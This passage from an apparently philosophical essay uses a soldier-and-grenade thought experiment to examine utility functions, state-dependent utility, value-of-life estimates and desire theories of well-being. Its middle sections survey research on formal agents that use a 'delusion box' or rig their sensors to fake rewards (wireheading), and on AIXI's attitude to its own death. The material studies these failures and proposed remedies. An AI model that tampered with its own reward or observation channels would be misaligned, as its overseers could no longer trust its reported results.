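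We can represent his preferences better with a pair of numbers, the chance that the five live and the chance that he lives, if he compares the second only when the first is tied. Covering the grenade gives (0.9, 0) and sheltering gives (0.2, 1), so he covers it. This ordering is called *lexical* because dictionaries sort words the same way, by first letter and then by second. His desires are still for events, so a failure of continuity doesn't support the reduction. But we can't represent those desires with a utility function that assigns one ordinary number to each outcome.

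A lexical ordering makes extreme predictions. This soldier would cover the grenade even to raise the chance that the five survive from 0.2 to 0.2001. He would also refuse an afternoon's leave if his absence made them even slightly less safe, because his own enjoyment could never outweigh a risk to them. Few people who say they would never gamble with their friends' lives behave like this.

Such a person may simply have a very high threshold. Suppose he would accept the lottery once the chance that all six live rose above 0.9999. Dying for the five then has a utility of 99.99. If surviving alone has a utility of 0.01, his break-even chance for covering the grenade is

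(0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.01) / 99.99 ≈ 0.2001

This is so close to the lexical threshold of 0.2 that we could hardly tell the two men apart by what they did. We can also offer someone only a limited number of lotteries, and if he refuses them all, that doesn't show that he would refuse every possible one.

He might also refuse because he thinks it would be a betrayal to stake his friends' lives on a lottery, even one with excellent odds. Losing would then mean that all six die because he gambled, which is a different outcome from all six simply dying. This fifth outcome may be worse than any of the four. We could avoid this problem by asking him which of two situations he would rather be in, without making him responsible for either.

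### Aumann's letter to Savage

We might also check the soldier's estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 by seeing how he bets, which is a traditional way to measure beliefs. Suppose we offer him a bet that pays him $100 if he covers the grenade and the five live. He thinks he would very probably win, but he may not pay a cent for the bet, since he would be dead when the money arrived. If we judged his beliefs by his bets, we would wrongly conclude that he had no hope of saving anyone.

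This is the problem of *state-dependent utility*, in which the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which the person receives it. The mathematician Robert Aumann raised it with Savage in private letters, which the economist Jacques Drèze later published. Aumann's side appears as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). His example was a man whose wife is gravely ill.

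Baccelli (2015) develops the example in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon, and she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. He thinks success and failure are equally likely. If she survives, a prize of x will have a utility of x for him, but if she dies, he will become more cautious and the same prize will have a utility of only √x.

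The theorist first offers the soldier a choice between two bets, each with a prize of 100. One pays if the operation fails, and the other pays if some event occurs that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if the operation succeeds. The bet on failure is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the other bet and seems to think failure is less likely than that event. The theorist then cuts the prize to 9. Now the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he chooses the bet on failure and seems to think the opposite. His beliefs haven't changed, and Baccelli argues that he isn't irrational either. The method works only for people whose attitude to risk is the same in every state.

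In another version, Mr Smith would become an ascetic if his wife died, and would find money a burden. So he would rather bet on something impossible than on the operation failing, even though he thinks it has a one in three chance of failing.

We could describe the prizes more fully, so that 100 with his wife alive and 100 as a widower are different consequences. Savage's broad definition of a consequence allows this, but that definition causes trouble elsewhere in his theory. Gaifman and Liu (2018) explain in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that Savage needs a *constant act* for every consequence, an act that would produce that consequence in every state. Even his omelette example would require an act that makes a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. Mr Smith would have to consider an act that gives him 100 and a living wife in the state where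 the operation has killed her.

The soldier's case is worse because each of his four outcomes specifies whether the five live. He can't get an outcome in which they die if they will live whatever he does, or one in which they live if they will die whatever he does, so none of the four outcomes is possible in every state. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts of different value are enough for Savage's theory when acts have finitely many possible consequences, but the soldier's table contains no constant acts.

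Our lotteries avoid this difficulty because we told the soldier the probabilities instead of inferring them from his bets. He has to imagine that all six men have a 0.8 chance of living, but he doesn't have to imagine the five surviving in a state where they die. The prizes already include his own death, so their value can't change when he dies.

For our soldier, his comrades' survival adds 70 if he lives and 80 if he dies, so it is worth no less to him if he isn't alive to enjoy it. If he wanted them to live mainly so that he could enjoy their company, the 80 would be much smaller, and if that were his only reason it would be 0. The function can represent a man like that too. Both numbers measure what the soldier values now, while he is alive to choose. Baccelli makes a similar point about Mr Smith, who can evaluate a bet without having to agree with the man he would become as a widower.

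Betting has a further drawback when the person can influence the result. *States and Eventualities* argues that decision theorists implicitly assume that states are independent of the process by which they observe someone's preferences. Offering the soldier a large sum if the five die would give him a reason to let them die. On the other hand, because he can help them, we have evidence about what he wants that we lack for Mr Smith, who can only wait for news. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) says many theorists have thought the problem solvable only when the agent has some influence over the event. He argues that it can be solved even without such influence. But he concluded in his earlier paper that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices. Our questions to the soldier also rely on such preferences, since nobody could offer him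 those lotteries.

### Real choices about the risk of death

The soldier's answers about imaginary lotteries may not match what he would do. Harsanyi describes people who pretend to have a preference because they think it fashionable or sophisticated, and who may eventually convince themselves that they have it. A soldier who admires self-sacrifice could easily do the same.

His answers could be quite inaccurate without changing the result. If surviving alone has a utility of 30, he covers the grenade as long as dying for the five has a utility above about 49, so the true figure could be far below 80. But if terror changes what he wants in the last three seconds, his earlier answers might not predict what he does, even if they were sincere.

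Soldiers make real choices that affect their risk of dying. Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, studied about 430,000 US Army soldiers who finished their first term of service between 2002 and 2010 and had to decide whether to reenlist. The army offered lump-sum bonuses that varied by occupation and over time, and individual soldiers couldn't negotiate them. For infantrymen, the chance of dying during a four-year term rose from 3.5 per 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 per 1,000 in 2007, while for mechanics who serviced wheeled vehicles it rose from 2.0 to 4.9.

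The researchers estimated how the probability of reenlisting changed with the bonus and the risk of death. They controlled for factors including occupation, age, education, test scores, local unemployment and the chance of deployment to a combat zone. Their strictest comparisons were between soldiers who had enlisted in the same year, for the same length of time and in the same occupation. In total, 45.3% of soldiers reenlisted. An extra $1,000 in bonus raised the probability by 0.46 percentage points, and one more expected death per 1,000 soldiers over four years lowered it by about 0.26 points.

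To keep reenlistment steady when the risk rises by 1 in 1,000, the army would therefore have to pay each soldier about 0.26/0.46 × $1,000 = $565 more. Across 1,000 soldiers, it would spend $565,000 more and could expect one additional death from the added risk. Economists call this total the *value of a statistical life*. Across many versions of the analysis, Greenberg and colleagues estimate it at between $500,000 and $900,000, at most a tenth of typical estimates for the American labour market as a whole.

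It would be a mistake to conclude that a soldier would sell his life for $565,000. Suppose that living without a bonus has a utility of 100 to him, that death has a utility of 0, and that he doesn't care about leaving money to anyone. He will accept a risk r of dying in return for a bonus only if

(1 − r) × U(living with the bonus) > 100

At a risk of 1 in 1,000, living with the bonus must be worth only slightly more than 100.1. At a risk of one half it must be worth more than 200, and when death is certain no bonus is enough, because the left side is 0. So a man can accept a few hundred dollars for a small risk and refuse any amount for certain death. In the army data, the price also rises with the risk. Among men in combat occupations, the estimated value of a statistical life is $180,000 when the four-year risk is 1 per 1,000, $370,000 at 8 per 1,000 and $2.02 million at 24 per 1,000.

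The estimates also differ by occupation. At a risk of 8 per 1,000, the figure for men in noncombat occupations is $2.808 million, more than seven times the figure for men in combat occupations. Greenberg and colleagues attribute this to people who mind risk less choosing the more dangerous jobs. But tolerance for risk isn't the same as concern for others, so the bonus a man would need to reenlist may not show whether he would cover a grenade to save his friends. A cautious man might demand a great deal of money to stay in the army and still do it.

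Most importantly, the soldier on the grenade isn't paid. He gives up his life so that five particular people can live, and the reenlistment study doesn't vary what a soldier's death would do for anyone else. Some soldiers may well reenlist because their friends are staying, and greater danger might strengthen that motive if they feel their friends need them more. The estimated response to danger would then reflect both their fear for themselves and their loyalty, and the data on bonuses and deaths couldn't separate the two.

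To estimate the soldier's 80 in the same way, researchers would need to know how the proportion of soldiers who cover a grenade changes with the chance of saving the others. They would have to observe many soldiers in that position and learn what chance of success each man thought he had. The medal records aren't enough because they leave out the soldiers who took shelter.

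## Applying a utility function over events when only perceptions are available

The soldier's four numbers belong to outcomes in the world, but all he has to go on is what he sees and hears. A reader's comment on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* turns this into an objection to event-based functions:

1. Apart from what it inherits genetically, an agent learns about the world only through its senses. We can even treat its knowledge of its own state as coming from internal sensors.
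2. So any utility function it can compute must take sense data as its input.
3. To apply a function over world-states, the agent would first have to reconstruct the world from its sense data. The whole calculation would then lead from sense data to a number.
4. So every event-based function an agent can compute is also a perception-determined one.

The screening-off argument concerned what controls a decision, whereas this one concerns the information that goes into it. Most of it is correct. Let h be the agent's history, meaning everything it has perceived and done so far. From h the agent works out how probable each world-state is, and then averages:

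V(h) = Σ P(w given h) × u(w)

V depends only on the agent's history, as the commenter says, but it is the agent's estimate of u, which measures how good things are. A nurse judges a child's fever by a thermometer, so her estimate depends on the reading. But she wouldn't dip the thermometer in cold water to lower the reading, because she wants to bring down the fever.

The soldier values the survival of the five at 80 and their deaths at 0. As he lies on the grenade, his estimate of the utility is 72 whichever is about to happen.

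The difference affects what an agent does when it can change its future perceptions without changing the event, as the soldier could by taking the guilt-removing pill. If he took it and sheltered, he would later be certain that all six had lived, so his estimate would be 100. But he has to choose using his current beliefs, under which sheltering with the pill is still worth 44 and covering the grenade is worth 72. He might value surviving alone at more than 30 because the pill would spare him some guilt, but he would still cover the grenade unless that value rose above 65.

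The pill works only because he forgets taking it. Suppose an agent remembers all its actions and updates its beliefs correctly. If it is considering an act a, and h′ stands for the histories that might follow, then

Σ P(h′ given a) × V(h′) = Σ P(w given a) × u(w)

The average of the estimates the agent expects to have later equals its current estimate. The agent can't make an act look better by arranging to see favorable evidence, because it will remember that it arranged the evidence.

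### The delusion box

Researchers have studied this problem in mathematical models where, at each step, an agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. The agent is only a rule for choosing actions, and its "wants" are whatever the rule maximises. A *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a number called a reward with each observation and maximises its total reward.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau gave these agents a *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument as a pair of inequalities. Let rewards range from 0 to 1, let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can expect without using the box if there is one. Then:

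Value of using the box ≥ P × 1

Value of not using it ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1

If the box exists, the agent can set it to report a reward of 1 every time. If it doesn't exist, the agent gets at least 0 by trying to use it. If the agent doesn't try to use the box, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. Suppose P, the probability that the box exists, is 0.9 and r is 0.7. Trying to use the box is then worth at least 0.9, and not trying is worth at most 0.63 + 0.1 = 0.73, so the agent tries to use it.

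Under these inequalities, the agent prefers the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.77 in this example. For an agent that could earn an average of 0.99 honestly, P would have to exceed about 0.99. But an agent can explore until it is almost certain that the box exists, so it will eventually prefer the box to any honest average below 1. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

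The agent is acting correctly by its utility function, which depends only on the rewards it observes, and the box supplies those rewards. If a soldier's utility depended only on hearing good news about his comrades, he would have the same reason to forge the news.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about an agent that seeks observations showing it has reached a goal, and about one that tries to predict its next observation correctly. However, they argue that a *knowledge-seeking agent*, which tries to bring about histories it considers improbable, would not consistently use the box. Presumably it learns little from observations it has written itself. So not every utility function over perceptions leads to self-deception, but Hibbard wants a solution that also works for agents with more ordinary aims.

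### Computing utility from a model

Hibbard uses his own dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgment on his model of the world rather than on a current perception of them. He would avoid a delusion that stopped him from knowing how the dogs were, but he is happy to watch a film because it doesn't change his beliefs about the real world.

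A *model-based utility function* works in the same way. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the states of that model, including states it can't observe. To choose a model, Hibbard multiplies the probability that each candidate gives to the agent's history by a prior probability that favours shorter programs, and takes the candidate with the highest result. For example, a model that produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. If q is the chosen model and z is a possible history of its internal states, the utility of h is

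u(h) = Σ P(z given h and q) × u(h, z)

This is the same kind of average as V. It depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent can account for the effects of its own tampering.

Hibbard tests the idea on a small environment with three true-or-false variables. They follow a fixed cycle, except that one has a 0.01 chance of taking the wrong value at each step. The agent normally sees two variables and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It also has a delusion box that can make the two visible variables appear to have any values it chooses.

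Using the box would not raise this agent's score. If it keeps observing the environment, it can work out the hidden variable every time. If it turns on the box, it has to extrapolate from its last real observations, and the random errors accumulate. After a hundred steps, its guess would be right only about 66% of the time, and its accuracy would eventually fall towards 50%. Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned the correct model of this environment never uses the box.

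Hibbard acknowledges that two examples and a plausible explanation don't prove that every model-based agent behaves this way. His explanation also depends on the agent having a use for new information. In an environment without randomness, an agent that had learned a perfect model would gain nothing from further observation, so it would not have this reason to avoid the box.

The soldier is in a similar position once he is on the grenade. He has no decisions left to make, so learning whether the five survive could not help him save them. That is why a man who cares about what happens to them can accept never finding out. Before he chooses, though, he needs accurate perceptions to know whether the grenade is live and where his friends are standing.

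Hibbard also argues that, under some standard assumptions, agents will not choose to change their own utility functions. For example, suppose a pill would make the soldier stop caring about his comrades, so that he would shelter without regret. He would judge the pill by his current utility function, under which it would lead him from an act worth 72 to one worth about 44. He would therefore refuse it, though a man who wanted only to feel better would have good reason to take it.

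### Learning what to value

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define the two kinds of agent side by side. For an act a that may lead to a state s and an observed reward r, they write in effect:

Reward agent: Σ P(s given a) × P(r given s) × r

Utility agent: Σ P(s given a) × u(s)

Their reward agent playing chess would reprogram its sensors to report a win if it were clever enough, while a utility agent would try to reach a winning position on the board. They compare this with the debate about Nozick's experience machine, which the reward agent would enter and the utility agent would not.

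But we can't tell the two agents apart by the domain of their utility functions alone, because the state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that assigns each state the reward the sensors register in it. An agent with this function would be as willing to deceive itself as a reward agent. They exclude such cases by requiring utility to depend only on the parts of the state other than the delusion.

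They also consider agents that don't yet know their utility function. It is hard to write down a function for a vague goal such as making people happy, so a designer might let the agent treat rewards as evidence about what to value. This creates another opportunity for self-deception. Suppose the agent thinks losing at chess is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, while a neutral position is worth 0 in either case. It could lose on purpose and set its sensors to report a reward of 1. It would then conclude that losing is good and value what it had done at 1, so it prefers this plan to the neutral position.

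Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to acts that don't bias the evidence. The agent may take an act only if, in every state that might result, the probability it assigns to each reward matches the probability implied by its present beliefs about what is valuable. Rigging the sensors to report a reward of 1 fails this test, because it makes that reward certain when the agent's beliefs imply a probability of only 1/3. The agent then values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from rewards it has not rigged. The result covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work.

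A person can make the same mistake. A soldier who wants to do what is right, but isn't sure what that is, could take a pill that convinces him that saving himself is right. He would then feel sure that he had done the right thing, although he had no new reason to think so.

### What death is worth to an agent that maximises reward

The soldier's choice also requires him to assign a value to his own death. Some formal agents have such a value even though nobody chose it for them. The best-known example is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable account of its environment and gives more weight to simpler ones.

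The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.8, the agent has a 0.2 chance of never observing or doing anything again. The paper proves that an agent that maximises reward then behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0.

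This makes its behaviour depend on where the reward scale begins. Suppose an agent can either die now or survive for ten more steps with a reward of 0.6 at each. We then subtract 1 from every reward:

| | Survive for ten steps | Die now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original rewards | 6 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 from every reward while alive | −4 | 0 |
| Subtract 1 from every reward, including those after death | −4 | −10 |

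The agent survives in the first and last rows and dies in the middle one. Normally, subtracting a constant makes no difference, because every option loses the same amount. Here the agent loses the constant only on steps when it is alive, so it loses more by living longer. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards can't be negative, it avoids any act that is certain to kill it, as long as some other act is worth more than 0. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an act whenever it can.

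Setting death at 0 in the soldier's running total of experience has the same effect. If we subtract 2 from the value of each of his 292,000 ordinary hours, the total for survival falls to −292,000 while death stays at 0. We could subtract 58 from all his event-based utilities without changing his choice because the two outcomes in which he dies have their own utilities, which fell by the same amount as the others.

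AIXI also becomes steadily more confident that it is safe. Suppose a soldier thinks it equally likely that every patrol carries a 0.1 chance of death and that patrols are harmless. After he survives 20 patrols, the probability he gives to the dangerous theory has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.11. This happens even if that theory is true, because he can never observe his own death. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to 0 along the history it lives through, whatever the real risk. AIXI may still believe that some act it has never tried would kill it.

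*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which assign a number to each possible history of interaction instead of adding up rewards. This requires deciding what a history is worth when a hypothesis predicts only its beginning. The missing probability can be treated as the chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next. They therefore consider computing expected utility with *Choquet integrals*, a way of averaging when the probabilities are imprecise.

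A cautious average of this kind assigns the missing probability the value of the worst possible continuation. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that continuation is worth 0, the same as death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the worst continuation over ten steps is worth −10, so the agent no longer prefers to die. Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's usual value function as a special case, but find that Choquet integrals can't represent the most general expected utilities that the death interpretation allows.

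Even this wider class can't represent what the soldier wants. His history is the same whether the five live or die, so any function over histories gives both outcomes the same value. To value them differently, he needs a model of the world that continues after his last observation, and a utility function that depends on what happens after that.

### Preference solipsism

Rob Bensinger calls AIXI's attitude *preference solipsism*, meaning that everything it ultimately prefers concerns its own inputs or internal state. In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), he traces this and other faults to the way AIXI predicts. AIXI treats the world as a mechanism that produces its experiences, separated from it by a barrier that only perceptions and actions can cross. In the comments on the post, he adds that a clever agent that valued things outside its head would not tamper with its own mind to create happy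 delusions, because it would not expect this to improve the world.

One commenter, jimrandomh, agrees that a utility function over a sensory channel is hopeless, because it is either wrong or has a second system hidden inside it for inferring what the world is like. But he sees no reason why an agent that learns as AIXI does must have such a function. Its utility could depend on its model of the world instead, and another commenter mentions that Alex Mennen has described a version of AIXI like this. If jimrandomh is right, preference solipsism results from what AIXI maximises, and we could remove it without changing how AIXI learns.

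Bensinger doubts that such an agent could fully understand a world without itself. He says all its hypotheses concern its own internal states and their possible causes, so it can't directly represent states of the world that don't include it. A commenter, Cyan, replies that each hypothesis is a program that models a whole universe, which can contain times and places where the agent doesn't exist. Cyan's reply is enough for the soldier, who doesn't need to know what being dead is like to think about five men going home.

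Bensinger worries that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own hardware because it can't represent its experiences ending. Cole Wyeth comments, however, that ordinary AIXI does consider histories that end, because some programs run forever without producing any more output. He also reports that Hutter doesn't expect this problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera can learn about its hardware by watching itself act, much as a person writing a letter sees his own hand.

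These replies may well solve the anvil problem for AIXI, but they don't make it less solipsistic, because an agent could understand its own death perfectly and still be indifferent to everything that happens afterwards.

### When the model is wrong

An agent that values events relies on its model to predict which events its acts will bring about. If the model is wrong, the agent can choose well by its own standards and still get a result it doesn't want. Suppose the soldier thinks that covering the grenade gives the five a 0.9 chance of surviving, but the blast is so strong that the real chance is 0.3. His break-even chance is 0.55, so he would have taken shelter if he had known.

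More evidence usually helps, but it can also mislead. In Hibbard's small environment, the random errors might coincide with one of the agent's actions, and the agent would then learn a model in which the action causes them. He expects this to be very unlikely after long training, though an unlimited number of such coincidences is possible. Similarly, a soldier who touched the door frame before every patrol on which nobody was hurt might come to believe that this protects his friends. The more he cares about them, the more risk he will take to go back and touch it.

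Someone who cares only about his own experiences can also be wrong about what he will enjoy, but he usually finds out, as when he orders a dish and dislikes the taste. Someone who gives money to a distant charity may never learn that it achieved nothing. If the soldier is wrong about the grenade, he can't find out, and caring about the right thing doesn't prevent this.

### When a new theory leaves the event undefined

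An event-based function can also fail when the agent's model improves. Its designer or owner describes the valued event in terms of one theory of the world, and a better theory may contain nothing that matches the description. De Blanc called this problem an *ontological crisis* in 2011.

A simple case is a mother who wants above all for her dead son's soul to be at peace, and who then stops believing in souls. Her new picture of the world contains neither the peace she wanted nor the torment she feared, so her old preferences no longer rank anything in it.

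Hibbard faces this problem because his agents have to learn their models. When an agent has a complete model of its environment from the start, as in chess, its designer can define utility directly in terms of that model. In the physical world, the designer knows only some things in advance, so the utility function has to begin with a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent must find something in its learned model that fits. If nothing fits, the agent fails, or keeps learning in case something later does. Several things might also fit equally well. Hibbard thinks people attach their motives to parts of their models in much the same way, and that these attachments may change as they learn more.

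The soldier's own function depends on what counts as "living". Before machines could keep a body breathing, people rarely had to ask whether someone was alive if his heart was beating but his brain had permanently stopped working. Suppose the soldier has never considered this question. In a variant of the case, covering the grenade gives a 0.5 chance that all five recover and a 0.4 chance that all five end up in this state. His function assigns 80 to their living and 0 to their dying, but it has no value for this third outcome.

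He could translate the new outcome into the old terms by deciding how far it counts as living. Let t be 1 if it counts fully and 0 if it doesn't count at all. Covering the grenade is then worth

0.5 × 80 + 0.4 × 80t = 40 + 32t

If sheltering is still worth 44, he should cover the grenade when t is greater than 0.125 and take shelter when it is smaller. More medical facts might help him make up his mind, but neither the facts nor his old utilities imply a value for t. He has to decide what he cared about when he wanted them to live. Most people would probably answer quickly that they wanted their friends to wake up and go home, and would set t near 0, but a formal agent needs a rule for making such translations.

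An ontological crisis is different from describing the outcomes too coarsely. If the soldier already cared whether his friends would wake up, our description left out a distinction he was making. In an ontological crisis, he had never made that distinction before the crisis began.

An agent that maximises a reward signal avoids this difficulty, because it receives the reward as a number whatever it believes about the world. Hibbard points out that this assumes something in the environment already reports accurately what the agent ought to do. People don't receive such a number, and a new theory can also divide the experiences they want into distinct kinds. Someone who had always aimed at "pleasure" might learn from Berridge's experiments that wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain, and would then have to decide which he had meant.

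## Whether the sacrifice is good for the soldier

Covering the grenade is worth 72 to the soldier and sheltering is worth 44, but this does not by itself show that covering it is better for him. The economist D. M. Winch built that inference into his definitions. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) quotes a passage in which Winch defines utility as whatever a person tries to maximise, and then treats a rise in someone's utility as the same thing as his being better off.

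By that reasoning, a man who dies at 25 with his comrades safe (80) is far better off than a man who outlives them by fifty years (30). But we found these numbers by asking the soldier which prospects he would choose, not which would be better for him. He could consistently say that he would be much better off sheltering but would still rather save the others.

Winch's step differs from the old confusion of utility with pleasure. Someone can accept that the soldier wants his comrades to live, and wants it for its own sake, and still think that getting what he wants is what makes him better off. Philosophers call this the desire theory of *well-being*, which is how good a life is for the person living it.

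### Overvold's argument and Brandt's concession

In 1972 the philosopher Richard Brandt defended a version of the desire theory on which a person's good is whatever he would most want, all things considered, if he had full information. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argues that such theories make self-sacrifice impossible:

1. Suppose that the best act for a person is the one he most wants to perform, all things considered, when he has full information.
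2. When someone acts voluntarily, he does what he most wants to do.
3. So if he is also fully informed, what he does is best for him.
4. An act is a self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, informed, and worse for the person than something else he could have done.
5. So nobody can ever sacrifice himself.

Overvold rejects the theory that what is best for a person is whatever he most wants when he knows what he is doing. If the theory were true, no one could knowingly sacrifice his own interests, and people plainly can. His example is a father who gives up his life so that the insurance money will send his four sons to college. The father knows what he is doing and wants this more than anything else, so the theory implies that he lost nothing by it.

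One might object to the second step because people sometimes act from duty and not from desire. Overvold answers that he uses "want" for anything that motivates a person, including a sense of duty. We have used "utility" just as broadly, so the soldier's 80 includes any duty or loyalty that motivates him. This makes the second step hard to deny, but it also makes the supposition much bolder, because it implies that acting on any motive, even duty or loyalty, serves a person's own interest.

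Several critics have called the result a kind of egoism. The soldier can still want the five to live for their own sake, so it isn't psychological egoism as we defined it. But the theory would make it true by definition, without any evidence about soldiers, that he could never knowingly choose what is worse for himself.

Brandt accepted the argument. He wrote in 1982 that we can tell self-interest and self-sacrifice apart only if people have some desires whose satisfaction does not serve their own interests. A sacrifice requires that what a person chooses differ from what is good for him, and the two cannot differ if satisfying any desire adds to his welfare in proportion to the desire's strength. According to Overvold, Brandt had already given up his 1972 view by the time the paper appeared.

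### Counting only some desires

Overvold's own remedy is to count only desires for things that logically could not happen unless the person existed at the time. The soldier's desire to be alive tomorrow counts towards his self-interest, but his desire that the five be alive tomorrow doesn't, because they could be alive whether or not he exists then. Without his concern for the five, the soldier would shelter, so sheltering is best for him and covering the grenade is a sacrifice.

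Heathwood thinks this excludes too much. If a fan's heart is set on his team winning tonight and it wins, things have gone well for him in at least that respect, even though the team could have won without him. Overvold can reply that the win benefits the fan by making him happy, and that he has to exist to be happy.

The remedy also admits too many desires. A man can't do his duty unless he exists, so his desire to do it passes the test. If the soldier covers the grenade mainly because he wants to do his duty, Overvold's theory may imply that dying was best for him, whereas a soldier who did the same out of affection would have made a sacrifice. Brandt (1991), in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, noticed that on this view acting morally might never be against a person's interests if acting morally was one of his major interests. He found the suggestion ingenious but somewhat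 counterintuitive.

By contrast, Barrett (2025) argues in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that a desire has a *target*, the person for whose sake we have it, as well as an object and a strength. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, but the object is the same. Barrett proposes that a thing is good for someone to the extent that he desires it for his own sake. The soldier wants the five to live for *their* sake, so their survival doesn't count towards his well-being. Nor does doing his duty, unless he wants to do it for his own sake.

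This fits the soldier well, but it relies on a fact about him that we haven't measured, which is whether his desire is for his own sake or for someone else's. Even an ultimate desire can be either, and Barrett treats the difference as a basic feature of desires that nothing simpler explains. The soldier would accept the same lotteries either way, and we would still arrive at 80. So even if Barrett's version of the desire theory is true, we can't infer the soldier's well-being from his utility function.

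### Heathwood's defence of the desire theory

In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) counts all of a person's desires but uses them differently from the theory Overvold criticizes. On that theory, the best life for a person is the one he prefers among those open to him. Heathwood would instead add up the satisfied desires in each life, weighted by intensity, and subtract the frustrated ones. On his view, the best life is the one with the greatest balance, even if the person now prefers another.

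To apply this to the soldier, suppose that:

- His desire for the five to live adds 30 if it comes true and takes away 30 if it doesn't.
- His present desire to survive adds or takes away 10.
- Each further year of life brings a balance of 10 from the desires he will have then.
- If he shelters and the five die, grief takes 8 off each of the next ten years.

If he lives another fifty years after the five die, his total is 500 − 80 − 30 + 10 = 400. The same method gives the totals for the other outcomes. The two columns below use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

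| | What he prefers | Balance of satisfied desires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He dies, the five live | 80 | 20 |
| He dies, the five die | 0 | −40 |
| He lives, the five live | 100 | 540 |
| He lives, the five die | 30 | 400 |
| Covering the grenade | 72 | 14 |
| Sheltering | 44 | 428 |

The soldier prefers to cover the grenade, but sheltering is much better for him. If we counted only the desires he has now, covering would come out ahead, by 14 to −8. Sheltering is better because of fifty years of desires that he hasn't formed yet, which don't move him much in the three seconds he has. Heathwood says the same about Overvold's father, who would have felt guilty from time to time but got over it and lived a long and satisfying life.

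An opponent could insist that anyone who vividly understood all this would prefer the life with the greater balance. Heathwood replies that people put off going to the dentist even when they know perfectly well that they will regret it. He also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she enjoys a life of decadence and no longer minds that everyone else is miserable. In the other, she toils, hates it, and no longer cares that everyone else is flourishing. The first life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent now.

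He has another reason for not letting present preferences decide. A man might prefer the short life at 25 but, if he took shelter and lived to 60, be very glad of the long one. A theory that ranks lives by the man's preferences would then have to give the same life two overall values, depending on when we asked him.

Adding up all the desires in a life has its own problem, which Derek Parfit (1984) illustrates in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Someone gets you addicted to a drug and gives you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you wake with a very strong desire for an injection and satisfy it at once, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. You satisfy many more strong desires than before, but your life is no better. Parfit suggests counting only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. But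 if the soldier's global preference is for a short life that ends by saving his friends, Overvold's problem arises again.

A person can also make a sacrifice without losing any later satisfactions. In one of Heathwood's examples, you badly want the last slice of pizza but tell your friend to take it, and you go on preferring that your friend had it. You gave something up even though you got what you most wanted.

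In his later paper, Heathwood answers both problems by separating two senses of "desire". In the *behavioural* sense, you want whatever you are disposed to try to get. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, you want what appeals to you and you are enthusiastic about. You wanted, in the behavioural sense, your friend to have the pizza, but only eating it yourself appealed to you. The addict may likewise feel compelled to take the drug without finding it attractive. Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction matters for well-being.

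Suppose one soldier reluctantly covers the grenade purely from duty, while another does it because he loves his comrades. For the dutiful soldier, success satisfies only a behavioural desire and does him no good. The loving soldier gets something that genuinely appeals to him, which is good for him but doesn't make up for the fifty years of life he loses. On this account both soldiers make a sacrifice, so it handles duty better than Overvold's does.

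On this view and the figures above, covering the grenade would be better for a soldier who had less than about six years to live anyway, even if those years would have been good ones. Heathwood might accept this. He discusses Alice, who spends Friday night volunteering at a soup kitchen instead of dancing. If she would have spent the whole evening at the disco wishing she were at the kitchen, he doubts that she sacrificed anything, though he adds that we can still admire her. This is plausible for one evening, but it is harder to believe that a man who gives up five good years of life sacrifices nothing.

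### Keeping the function and dropping the desire theory

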